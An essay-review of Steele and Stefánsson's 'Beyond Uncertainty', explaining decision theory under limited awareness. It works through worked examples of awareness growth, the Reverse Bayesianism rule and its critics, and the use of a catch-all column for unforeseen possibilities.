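# Steele and Stefánsson's "Beyond Uncertainty" on deciding with unknown possibilities

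## Setting out a decision when some possibilities are missing from view

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty: Reasoning with Unknown Possibilities* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) is a short book in the philosophy of decision-making. It is about limited awareness, in which someone has to make a choice but has not thought of a possibility that bears on it. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this since the 1980s, usually calling it "unawareness". Until recently, most philosophers met it only in one part of the philosophy of science, which asked how scientists should allow for theories that nobody had yet formulated. Steele and Stefánsson treat it as a general problem about rational agents.

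Steele and Stefánsson want an account on which people can predict that they will become more aware, but not what they will become aware of. To predict the latter, they would have to be aware of it already. Still, people seem to learn where to expect new awareness. An official considering the underground storage of captured carbon, for example, has good reason to think it will have effects that nobody has listed, given the history of new technologies. Steele and Stefánsson offer their principles mainly as standards for judging whether an agent is rational, and only secondarily as advice, since someone whose picture of her situation has just changed may be unable to apply them.

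### A decision about a moth

*Beyond Uncertainty* starts from standard decision theory, which describes a choice in three parts. *Options* are the things the agent can do, *states* are the ways the world might be that affect how her options turn out, and an *outcome* is what results from one option in one state. The book's running example is a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat prickly pear, a non-native cactus, or keep uprooting the plants by hand.

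| | Moth eats the pear if released | Moth does not eat the pear if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | pear eradicated | pear thriving, resources wasted |
| Carry on as before | pear thriving | pear thriving |

Neither option is better in both states, so she has to consider how likely the states are. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1, and on the standard view rational credences obey the laws of probability. (One argument for this treats credences as betting odds. If someone's odds break those laws, a bookmaker could sell her a package of bets that is certain to lose her money.) She then ranks her options by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

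Suppose she thinks that the moth's appetite depends on the weather. Her credence that it will eat the pear is 0.6 if there is a drought and 0.9 if there is not, and her credence in a drought is 0.5. Her overall credence that it will eat the pear is the weighted average:

P(eats) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75

Suppose eradication has a utility of 10 for her, a thriving pear 0, and a thriving pear with wasted resources −2. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, while carrying on has an expected utility of 0. She may also find out about the drought before she chooses. If she learns A, *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for learning, requires her new credence in B to equal her old credence in B given A. Her credence that the moth will eat the pear therefore moves to 0.6 or 0.9, depending on what she learns. The expected utility of releasing the moth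 becomes 5.2 or 8.8, so she releases it either way.

This reasoning is in perfectly good order, and it leaves out something that a modern conservationist would think of at once. The moth might take to native plants and become a pest itself. Put that harm at 20 on the same scale, whatever happens to the pear, and any credence above 0.35 that the moth will become a pest makes the release the worse option. She could have followed every rule in the last few paragraphs and never found this out, because the rules concern only whether her attitudes hang together. She also overlooked some options, a targeted chemical treatment for one. (The real episode, in Australia in the 1920s, ended happily, since the moth did eradicate the cactus. Other introduced pest controls there did not end so well.)

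Steele and Stefánsson set this gap against a history in which decision theory has become steadily more subjective. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the outcomes and their probabilities are given, as in roulette, and only the strength of desires depends on the agent. Leonard Savage in 1954 and Richard Jeffrey in 1965 let the probabilities depend on the agent too, but their theories still take the states and outcomes as given. The natural next step is to let the list of possibilities depend on who is choosing and when.

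One can doubt whether this step is worth taking. Savage tied credence and desire to observable choices, and it is hard to imagine a choice that would reveal someone's attitude to an outcome she has never thought of without making her think of it. Steele and Stefánsson admit that they have no fully satisfying reply, but part of their reply is that Savage's own theory has a similar problem. It assumes preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments the agent believes to be impossible, which no experiment could offer her. A more practical doubt is that an agent can check her preferences for circularity and correct them, but she cannot search her own mind for possibilities she hasn't thought of. She can still investigate in ways likely to reveal missing contingencies, and plan what to do if she finds some.

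### What counts as being aware

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility in a given decision if and only if she could factor it in "without either further evidence gathering or reflection". Limited awareness therefore covers very different cases. Early industrialists left global warming out of their plans because it was beyond the science they had. Someone choosing a career may forget to consider her health, even though she understands that consideration perfectly well. The conservationist falls between these cases, since she has the concepts of a moth and of a pest but never thought to combine them.

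On this broad definition, awareness is always relative to a decision, so it doesn't measure what a person understands in general. A critic could also say that the definition merely gives ordinary absent-mindedness a technical name. Steele and Stefánsson accept the relativity and allow that people with other purposes may use a narrower definition. Theirs seems right for a theory of choice, because a consideration that the agent cannot bring to mind when she has to decide has no more influence on her decision than one she could never have understood.

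An agent may later learn of a possibility she had not thought of. *Beyond Uncertainty* classifies learning by whether the agent planned to learn something and whether what she learns was already in her model of the decision.

| | Familiar content | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | She expects news about the drought before choosing, and gets it | She expects to discover something relevant but cannot say what |
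| Unplanned | News about the drought arrives that she had not expected | She sees the moth land on a native plant and realises that it could become a pest |

If the content is familiar, she conditionalises, whether or not she expected the news, because she already has credences conditional on a drought. If the content is unfamiliar, she has no such credences. She has undergone *awareness growth*, meaning that she has come to entertain possibilities that were not in her model. The table also partly explains the opening puzzle, since an agent can foresee that she will discover something without foreseeing what it will be.

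### Building the possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson's formal model builds possibilities from a finite set X of *basic propositions*, which are simple claims that contain no "and", "or" or "not". The agent is aware of these propositions, and they fix her *awareness context*. A candidate possibility is a function that assigns true or false to every member of X, so n basic propositions yield 2ⁿ candidates. The agent rules out the candidates she regards as inconsistent, and the rest are her possibilities. Each proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. Negation, conjunction and disjunction become operations on these sets, so the propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or". Her credences are probabilities over that algebra.

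Steele and Stefánsson's example is a tenant who has heard that her rent might go up and wonders whether buying an apartment would make it easier to make ends meet. She considers four basic propositions: she rents, she buys, the rent is higher, and the rent is the same or lower. Each can be true or false, which gives sixteen candidate combinations. But she thinks that exactly one of the first two propositions is true, and exactly one of the last two, so only four candidates remain.

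She then realizes that the landlord might sell. She thinks a sale is incompatible with either level of rent. Five basic propositions make 32 candidates, of which she considers six possible: the old four, one in which she rents and the apartment is sold (leaving her homeless), and one in which she buys and it is sold. This is *expansion*, awareness growth that adds possibilities inconsistent with all the old ones. Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which will affect her only if she buys. Each buying possibility now splits in two. This is *refinement*, awareness growth that divides old possibilities into finer ones.

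| Stage | Possibilities if she rents | Possibilities if she buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | rent higher; rent same or lower | rent higher; rent same or lower | 4 |
| After expansion | the same two, and apartment sold | the same two, and apartment sold | 6 |
| After refinement | the same three | each of the three, with interest rates higher or with rates the same or lower | 9 |

The formal test for distinguishing expansion from refinement uses the length of a possibility, meaning the number of basic propositions that are true in it. A pure expansion adds possibilities without making any of them longer. A refinement lengthens some, as when "buy, rent higher", which contains two true propositions, becomes "buy, rent higher, interest higher", which contains three. Steele and Stefánsson present the tenant's last step as a pure refinement, but they define pure refinement so that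 no old possibility remains intact, and her three renting possibilities do. By their own definition the step is only a partial refinement. The discrepancy matters little. Interest rates move whether or not she buys, so a table that reflected this would have twelve cells, but the extra three would not affect her choice. In a later variant, in which she also wonders whether new neighbours will be noisy or quiet, every cell does split.

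"She buys" corresponds to two possibilities at the start, then to three, then to six. Steele and Stefánsson still treat it as one proposition throughout, a function that returns a different set of possibilities in each awareness context. Without some such assumption, nobody could compare the tenant's credences before and after her awareness grows. Joe Roussos thinks the matter needs its own theory. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), he splits awareness growth into those two stages and argues that philosophers must understand awareness revision before they can state a rule for belief extension.

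The idea of building states from what an agent can describe comes from economics. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) replaced the single state space of standard theory with a lattice of spaces, one for each vocabulary. Three facts p, q and r give eight spaces, ranging from one whose states specify none of the facts to one whose states specify all three. A state is a string that records which of the available facts are true, and each state in a richer space projects to exactly one state in a poorer space when the extra facts are deleted. They needed this structure because Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini had shown in 1998 that a standard state space allows only trivial unawareness, in which an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything. Heifetz and colleagues were also interested in cases with several agents, such as a firm's owner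 who has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, and a buyer of whom the reverse is true.

Steele and Stefánsson keep the construction and study one agent at a time, but they add a step in which the agent strikes out candidates that she considers impossible. This step matters when a new possibility appears, such as one in which the tenant rents and the apartment is sold. Deleting the sale from that possibility leaves a candidate in which she rents and the rent is neither higher, nor the same, nor lower. She had that candidate at the start and struck it out. The downward projection therefore fails, and in expansion the agent readmits, with a name attached, something she had wrongly declared impossible. In the economists' three-fact example, no string is ever struck out and all growth is refinement. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and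 Schipper 2006) does select states by consistency, but it tests them against an axiom system, whereas the book relies on the agent's own opinion.

### Is there always a "none of the above"?

Perhaps, then, the tenant should have kept that candidate. Philosophers often take propositions to be sets of possible worlds, and the set of all possible worlds stays the same when someone thinks of a new possibility. On this view, her first list must have contained an extra entry, "none of the above", which she splits into "apartment sold" and "something else again" when she thinks of the sale. Such an entry is called an *objective catch-all*, and because it stands for every possibility the agent has in fact left out, every expansion is a refinement.

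Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all, a proposition standing for "everything else", as a general model. Their main worry is that the agent may not be able to understand it. To think of "everything else" as the remainder of some whole, she would need a grip on the whole, and by hypothesis she cannot articulate parts of it. They object to the claim to cover all the remaining possibilities, not to vagueness, since sensible people have credences in very abstract propositions. A defender might reply that only the modeller sees the catch-all, while the agent implicitly gives it a credence of zero. They answer that the model would then describe how she looks to someone wiser, which is useful for some purposes but needlessly complicates a study of how she should reason from her own point of view. (A credence of zero would also be awkward, because conditionalisation could never raise it, nor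 the zeros that result from splitting the proposition.) Steele and Stefánsson also want a model with room for agents who don't suspect that they have missed anything, and they keep a more modest device, the subjective catch-all, for agents who do.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (*Philosophical Review*, 2024), Chloé de Canson defends catch-alls, such as "something else", against almost everyone who has written about them. The example is a person holding a wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. The usual objection is that this person has no principled way to assign a credence to "something else". De Canson answers that people often know a good deal about the something else. If the giver loves experimental literature, it may well be the likeliest of the three. A physicist who knows how many theories have been discarded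 can be confident that the true one is still unformulated. De Canson also argues that many ordinary propositions are no easier to assess. A person who knows no physics has as little idea what supersymmetry means as what "some other theory" means.

These are good replies to the worry about obscure content, but Steele and Stefánsson set that worry aside and ask how anyone could conceive of *all* the other ways. Another argument in de Canson's paper comes closer to answering that question. On the standard theory, anyone who entertains a proposition must also entertain its negation. So the person who entertains "a novel or poems" also entertains "neither", without having to think of each alternative. If logic or metaphysics settles what is necessary, regardless of what the agent has thought of, then "neither" is a real possibility and, like "it will not rain", belongs in her algebra even if her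 awareness never grows. On this view, awareness grows only when the agent learns to tell apart possibilities she used to lump together.

For the wrapped book this seems to me a sufficient answer.

The recipient can grasp "neither" through negation alone. The tenant is a harder case because she thinks the rent either goes up or does not, so "neither" is a contradiction in her algebra. De Canson says that agents like her mistake a contingent proposition for a necessary one. Orthodox theory already counts that as a failure of rationality, because of its notorious requirement of logical omniscience, that agents recognise every necessary truth. If this diagnosis is right, awareness growth adds no new difficulty. But Steele and Stefánsson want to know what rationality requires of the tenant *given* that she has overlooked something, and calling her irrational from the start does not answer that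 question.

It is not always clear which sort of agent one is dealing with, as Steele and Stefánsson concede about their own conservationist. If she had never asked whether the moth might become a pest, the discovery refines her possibilities, but if she had tacitly assumed that it would not, the discovery expands them. This concession gives some support to de Canson's suspicion that the distinction is not fundamental.

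The choice of model does affect the numbers. Suppose the tenant begins with a credence of 0.6 in a higher rent and 0.4 in the same or a lower one, and gives the sale a credence of 0.1 once she thinks of it. Without a catch-all, her old credences must fall so that the total stays at 1. If she shrinks them in proportion, as the rule called Reverse Bayesianism requires, they become 0.54 and 0.36. Her credence that the rent is higher, the same or lower then drops from 1 to 0.9, and conditionalisation cannot produce that change because it never lowers a credence of 1. If she had instead held back 0.1 for a catch-all from the beginning, she could have assigned it to the sale and left her other credences unchanged. De Canson's view requires every agent with an incomplete list to take some attitude to the remainder, while the book requires this only of those who suspect that there is one. The book's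 model can therefore describe the unsuspecting tenant as she sees herself, which is what its project needs. The catch-all model is tidier and easily explains how a proposition stays the same while the space around it changes.

Both kinds of growth only add to X, so the model cannot represent loss of awareness. This excludes forgetting, but also cases where people drop possibilities for good reasons. Steele and Stefánsson borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a believer in homeopathy discovers that it has no physical influence and stops counting it as a treatment option. They think this may be a real form of learning, closer to a scientific revolution than to the steady accumulation of facts, and they leave it for later work.

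Steele and Stefánsson also give no special treatment to options the agent has not thought of, such as the conservationist's chemical control. Options are propositions in their model, so a new one can enter X in the same way as a new state. But an option is also something the agent believes she can bring about at will, and they accept that discovering one may raise its own puzzles.

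## Revising credences when a new possibility comes to mind

When the tenant thought of the sale, her credences about the rent fell from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.54 and 0.36. It is not obvious why they should fall in proportion, and conditionalisation cannot settle the matter. Steele and Stefánsson split that rule into two requirements. After learning A, an agent should be certain of A, and her credences given A should stay as they were. With P for her old credences and P′ for her new ones:

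P′(A) = 1 and P′(B | A) = P(B | A)

Someone who learns A rules out the possibilities in which A is false and keeps her relative credences in the rest the same. The tenant instead added a possibility, a sale, and had no earlier credences about it to revise.

The second requirement is conservative, in that the agent changes only the credences that the new information bears on. This suggests that a similar requirement might hold when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility.

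### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from economics. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, argued that growing awareness should leave the relative likelihoods of old events alone. In the book's version, if A and B are basic propositions that exclude each other and each had some credence before, and P+ stands for credences after the growth, then

P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B)

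The name makes sense because the tenant's revision is conditionalising in reverse. If, after thinking of the sale, she learns that there will be none, conditionalising takes her credences from 0.54 and 0.36 back to their original values of 0.6 and 0.4.

Both restrictions on A and B are needed. The tenant also thinks the new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. A sale has no bearing on that, so those credences stay at 2/3 and 1/3 while her credence in a higher rent drops to 0.54. The ratio of "noisy" to "rent higher" therefore rises from about 1.11 to 1.23, without any mistake on her part. The rule doesn't apply to this pair because noise and a higher rent can occur together. The restriction to basic propositions is needed because the credences in "rent higher" and "rent not higher" always sum to 1, so a fixed ratio between them would prevent either from changing.

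The rule does not determine how much credence to give the sale. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, treat this as a key feature of the model and add an assumption that narrows the answer. Karni and Vierø showed elsewhere that the approach does not depend on expected utility, only on the agent's choices revealing a single probability measure.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) applied what is in effect the same rule to sets of rival scientific theories, and Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), applied it more widely. On refinement, Bradley thinks that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's mind about the coarse propositions. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be right in the settings its advocates had in mind, because rival theories exclude one another and, in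 Karni and Vierø's model, a newly discovered state excludes every old one. The rule becomes problematic when an old proposition can also be true in a new possibility.

### Where the ratios should change

Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions on whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never entertained special relativity. Once they did, it bore on those opinions. The book gives no figures, so these are only illustrative:

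| | Given Newton's theory | Given special relativity | With credence 0.5 in each theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative light (speed depends on the observer) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Non-relative light (it does not) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The physicists began with odds of 9 to 1 for relative light and ended with odds of 9 to 11. This change violates Reverse Bayesianism, yet they seem perfectly rational. An everyday example has the same structure. Someone sees their partner slip into their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party.

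Both of these are expansions, and one might hope to keep the rule for refinement. Steele and Stefánsson answer with a trip to the cinema. A film-goer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy, and she gives each genre 0.5. Then she realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She knows that the owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers. Again with illustrative numbers, suppose that her credence in simple language is 0.8, and that her credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is simple and 0.3 if it is difficult. Then

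P+(thriller) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Her credence in a comedy falls to 0.38. If she had thought simple and difficult language equally likely, it would have stayed at 0.5, so she needs both a link between language and genre and a reason to expect one sort of language. Bradley's remark about coarse categories does not account for the fact that she had this reason all along, in what she knew about the owner, but could not use it until she had the new category.

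Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, offers a case with no such hidden evidence. Someone wonders whether Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, knows nothing relevant, and gives each 1/3. On learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, this person redistributes the credences evenly over the four possibilities, so "liberal" rises to 1/2 and "conservative" falls to 1/4. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable, though not compulsory. The case is less convincing than the film. By the same reasoning, ten varieties of liberal would raise the credence that Jan is a liberal to 5/6. Pettigrew replies that political labels have no fixed hierarchy, so nobody can insist that the original three were the proper units, but that seems an equally good reason to distrust the even split.

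### The singer and the coin

Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, found a different problem. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing from the shower and has credence 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also has credence 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then she realises that there may be another tenant.

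"Landlord" is incompatible with both "Bob" and "a tenant", so Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of its credence to each of theirs at 1 to 1. The singer must be either the landlord or a tenant, so each of those stays at 0.5. Bob then stays at 0.5 too, so the guest must give zero credence to another tenant's being the singer, even after she thinks of that possibility.

One could let her keep the ratio of landlord to Bob and drop the other, but Mahtani has a second case in which this gives the wrong answer. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker then discovers that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Only the credence in "lion" should fall to make room for Stonehenge, since a second design does not make tails any likelier. The credences after the discovery in the table are illustrative.

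| | Before | After | Ratio to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | landlord 0.5; Bob (equivalent to "a tenant") 0.5 | landlord 0.4; Bob 0.4; other tenant 0.2 | landlord to Bob |
| Coin | heads 0.5; lion (equivalent to "tails") 0.5 | heads 0.5; lion 0.4; Stonehenge 0.1 | heads to tails |

The guest and the onlooker start with the same pattern of credences, and the new possibility has the same logical relations to the old ones in both cases. If they ought to revise their credences differently, no rule based only on those credences and relations can be right for both.

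Mahtani explains such revisions by proposing that people have attitudes even to propositions they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while a close friend who knew the flat well would be astonished, although the possibility had never occurred to either. If such attitudes count as credences, ordinary conditionalisation on whatever prompted the new thought may explain the change, and many supposed cases of unawareness disappear. On the book's definition, the visitor would still be unaware, because she could not have used the possibility without reflection. Mahtani also does not extend the explanation to radically new concepts, which are the harder cases for any theory of this kind.

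### A weaker rule

Defenders of Reverse Bayesianism tend to derive it from something they regard as more basic, namely that old credences should survive *conditional on how things were before*. Steele and Stefánsson call this Awareness Rigidity and state it as

P+(A | T*) = P(A)

where T* stands for "how things were before". To find it, one takes all the propositions that were true in every one of the agent's old possibilities, and picks the one that covers the fewest of her new possibilities. The tenant used to be certain that the rent would be higher, or the same or lower. That disjunction now covers everything except the sale, so it is her T*. For the physicists T* is Newton's theory. After a complete refinement, which splits every old possibility and adds none, T* covers the whole space.

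Awareness Rigidity holds in the relativity example. The physicists' credence in relative light given Newton's theory is still 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, even though their overall odds have reversed. But the rule fails in the film example, where T* covers every possibility. Conditioning on T* therefore changes nothing, and the rule requires the film-goer to keep her credence in "thriller" at 0.5 when she has good reason to raise it to 0.62.

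It fails for the coin too. The onlooker used to be certain of both "heads or tails" and "heads or lion". The latter covers fewer of the new possibilities, so it is T*, and

P+(lion | heads or lion) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The rule requires 0.5. The corresponding calculation for the shower gives Bob 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the guest complies. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can fail in a pure expansion. The film and the coin are both refinements, though the coin is only a partial one.

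### When the old ratios do hold

Credence ratios should often stay the same, and *Beyond Uncertainty* tries to specify when. *Restricted Reverse Bayesianism* preserves the ratio of the credence in A to the credence in B if Awareness Rigidity holds for both and the growth in awareness is *evidentially irrelevant* between them. Let N be the disjunction of the newly discovered basic propositions. The growth is irrelevant between A and B if both have zero credence given N, or if the ratio of their credences given N is the same as their old ratio.

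For expansion, the proof is short. T* and N divide up the new space, so

P+(A) = P+(T*) × P(A) + P+(N) × P+(A | N)

and likewise for B. If neither A nor B has any credence given N, the last term vanishes and each old credence shrinks by the same factor. If their ratio given N matches the old one, the last term is the same multiple of P(A) in one equation as of P(B) in the other. Either way the old ratio survives. In the case of relativity the condition fails, since given the new theory the ratio of relative to non-relative light is 0 to 1.

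Steele and Stefánsson offer the principle as a description of the well-behaved cases, not as a norm, because its conclusion follows logically from its conditions. They once hoped for more, since an abstract from Stockholm University for a talk by Stefánsson presents a restricted principle as "the proper extension of Bayesianism". An early draft relied on evidential irrelevance alone, but Mahtani's coin example is a counterexample to that version. Stonehenge rules out both heads and lion, so it counts as irrelevant between them, and the draft rule would have lowered both credences by the same proportion, to 0.45 each if Stonehenge gets 0.1. Becoming aware of another possible engraving would then have raised the onlooker's credence in tails to 0.55.

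In practice, an agent can ask whether the new possibility would, if true, be evidence for one old proposition over the other. A sale is no evidence about whether the neighbours will be noisy or quiet, so the tenant can keep those credences unchanged. As the coin example shows, the agent should also ask which propositions lose credence to the new possibility, since it may draw on only one of the two she is comparing. For a refinement like the film-goer's, she can ask whether the new category is connected to something she already knows.

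There is good laboratory evidence that people often keep the old ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with unforeseen events and finds no systematic departure from the rule. An earlier version adds that they had pre-registered both experiments, and that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen* ties the result to changes that leave elements of the old world in the new one. The evidence would count against Steele and Stefánsson only if people kept the old ratios when the new event favoured one side of the ratio, and were right to do so.

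### Can a defender explain the cases away?

One reply is that the propositions in the examples have changed. "The speed of light is the same for every observer" meant something different to a Newtonian than it does to someone who has heard of relativity, so the rule never required a fixed ratio between the old proposition and the new one. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. To the physicist, the sentence still makes the same claim about light, which is now more credible. Mahtani also points out that if every growth in awareness replaced the old propositions, the rule would lose its content, because there would be nothing left to compare.

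Roussos develops a more disciplined version of the idea. His model of awareness revision makes explicit which propositions an agent distinguishes in each state of awareness and which she identifies across them. Reverse Bayesianism then takes that identification as an input, which lets it handle cases like Mahtani's. Before the discovery, the onlooker did not distinguish "tails" from "lion", so someone must settle which of the two inherits the old credence of 0.5 before the ratio rule can apply. Roussos thinks agents should make the identification conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the growth in awareness has not disturbed, but he works this out only for a special case. The proposal moves much of the difficulty to the earlier step of identifying propositions, which may well be the right place for it.

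Another reply splits each example into two stages. Awareness first grows in accordance with Reverse Bayesianism, and some ordinary learning then shifts the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second stage would be an "odd, spontaneous learning event" with nothing to prompt it. That answer is too hasty for the relativity example, since their own description includes the physicists' "subsequent acceptance" of the theory, and acceptance normally comes from evidence. But the two-stage reply still fails for this example. Suppose that a physicist gives relativity a credence of only 0.05 on first hearing of it. Relative light falls to 0.855 and non-relative light rises to 0.145, so the odds have already dropped from 9 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. To keep them at 9 to 1, the physicist would have to start relativity at zero, and conditionalisation could then never raise it, as Mahtani notes about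 the other tenant.

A third reply applies best to the film. If the film-goer knew that the owner was simple-minded, she should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, from the start. On this view she is correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (*Mind*, 2021), agree that she already had most of what she needed. But it had not occurred to her that a film can be simple or difficult in its *language*, and she could not make the inference without that idea. In the book they add, crediting Alan Hájek, that if she has just found out that her earlier credences were flawed, it is unclear why rationality should require her to preserve their ratios.

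### From two failed rules to none

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general conservative rule governs awareness growth. They also offer an explanation of why such rules fail, since two failures alone cannot establish that conclusion. A conservative rule holds some credences fixed, so it needs a boundary between those that growth in awareness affects and those that it doesn't. They argue that there is no clear boundary, because in their model adding basic propositions changes the set of possibilities associated with *every* old proposition.

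The diagnosis is weaker than it seems, because a change in the underlying set of possibilities does not by itself give anyone a reason to change a credence. When the tenant thinks of interest rates, the possibilities in which the neighbours are noisy also change, yet her credence in noise rightly stays at 2/3. Mahtani's pair of cases is a better argument, because it counts against any rule that uses only old credences and logical form. It does not rule out a rule that uses more information, such as Roussos's, or the advice to keep credences fixed where the new possibility has no bearing, although someone must then judge case by case what it bears on. Steele and Stefánsson's more careful wording, that the prospects for a general rule are "very bleak", therefore fits the evidence better than a claim that no such rule exists.

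Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, by asking what six arguments that philosophers have given for conditionalisation imply when awareness, rather than evidence, grows. The arguments come in three pairs, each with one argument about practical gains and losses and one about the value of the credences themselves, such as their accuracy.

| Basis of the argument | What follows for awareness growth |
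|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for changing credences that has the highest expected value | No constraint |
| Avoid plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative | Present credences must be a weighted average of the credences one might end up with |
| Adopt the new credences that the old ones rate most highly | Keep all old credences in a refinement; no constraint in an expansion |

All six arguments support conditionalisation when the agent learns ordinary evidence. When her awareness grows, the arguments in the first row fail because her old possibilities do not specify how it will grow, so she cannot calculate what a plan is worth in each of them. The weighted-average requirement (a relative of Awareness Reflection, which the book defends for growth that the agent anticipates) is very permissive. Someone with credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left could plan to lower it to 5/12 on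 discovering two kinds of leftist, and to raise it to 7/12 on discovering two kinds of rightist. The requirement permits this bizarre plan because the two changes average out.

Only the last row yields a substantial rule, and Pettigrew thinks that it binds an agent only while her old credences keep their authority for her. Becoming aware of something new can make her step back from them, especially if she sees that she would have started out differently had she known of it. She may then set new starting credences and update them on all her evidence. This is a fairly general procedure, but not a conservative one, and Pettigrew does not say that she must follow it. The disruption is usually local. Discovering that Jan might be a leftist gives nobody a reason to revise an estimate of the number of white rhinos. (Philosophers who hold that a body of evidence permits only one set of credences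 escape the problem, because for them the old credences never had any authority.)

Some economists have also loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theory so that a discovery can rule out states that the agent had taken seriously. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even a slight lack of confidence in her prior may not appear to follow Reverse Bayesianism. In the model, she has several candidate priors and a second-order belief about which to trust. When she becomes aware of something new, she updates them all by Reverse Bayesianism and adopts the prior that is now most probable. She can therefore keep the old ratios within each prior and still change her mind about the old propositions by switching to a different prior.

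## Deciding when you suspect that something is missing

Neither the tenant nor the film-goer anticipated her new possibility. But people facing hard choices often suspect beforehand that they have left something out, and Steele and Stefánsson turn next to these cases. Unlike an unsuspected gap, a suspected one can play a part in deliberation, and often should.

An agent has reason to suspect that she is missing a possibility when she is about to do something unprecedented, or when her decision is at least as complicated as earlier ones in which she overlooked something. New technology often meets both conditions. When scientists sent messages between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, few people foresaw pocket computers with access to most of human knowledge. Being unaware of some possibilities can also be welcome, since part of a film festival's appeal is the chance to discover genres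 one has never heard of.

The economists Grant and Quiggin have tried to make such reasoning from experience precise. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), they show that on the standard logical treatment of belief, nobody can believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. They argue that induction can still support the thought. Under the test they set out in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), induction supports a proposition now if the agent finds that it was true at some earlier time and never finds that it was false. Anyone whose awareness has ever grown can therefore find support for "there are possibilities I am unaware of". Because a single surprise is enough to pass, the test would be of little use if Grant and Quiggin did not also let the agent judge from experience that she understands the consequences of some actions well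 enough.

### A column for the unknown

The main example in *Beyond Uncertainty* is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. One version would inject reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and an organization set up to study how to govern it admits that most of the side effects are unknown.

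A policy-maker who is considering it can allow for her ignorance in two places. The events she lists may be coarse. "Severe smog", for example, leaves open what else the particles would do. She can also add a column headed "??", for possibilities that are inconsistent with everything on her list. Steele and Stefánsson call this a *subjective catch-all*. It stands for possibilities that she suspects she has left out and may later be able to specify. With illustrative numbers, and all the listed events merged into one column, her table might be:

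| | Known events (credence 0.9) | ?? (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying is the better option in every event she can describe, yet its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so she abstains. The two options would have equal expected utility if the catch-all outcome were worth −90. Such caution is consistent with maximizing expected utility in this model, because the sum already includes her fear of the unknown.

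Small changes in the numbers can change the answer. If she keeps the −100 but lowers her credence in the catch-all from 0.1 to 0.09, deploying has an expected utility of 0.1 and becomes slightly better than abstaining. The zero in the bottom row is also questionable, because continued warming may have effects she hasn't foreseen. If abstaining is worth −20 in the "??" column and her credence in the catch-all stays at 0.1, abstaining has an expected utility of −2, and she should deploy.

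Once the table has a "??" column, finding out what belongs there splits an existing entry, so any expansion the agent anticipates is formally a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson accept this, but they distinguish "??" from the objective catch-all, which covers everything she has actually left out. In practice the two are closer than their definitions suggest. Her credences must sum to 1, so "??" has to cover every possibility she takes seriously but has not listed. In a later example about the weather, Steele and Stefánsson gloss "??" as "neither sunny nor clouded", which is the sort of negation that de Canson thinks anyone can grasp.

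### What choices reveal about the catch-all

An observer can learn something about the policy-maker's attitude to "??" without asking her to describe it. Suppose she would deploy if she were sure that one of the known events would occur, but abstains all things considered. If her preferences are otherwise coherent, the difference must come from "??". If her credence in "??" is 0.1, she must value deployment in that case at less than −90. The observer can't infer this from her refusal alone, because it would also fit a credence of 0.5 and a value just below −10.

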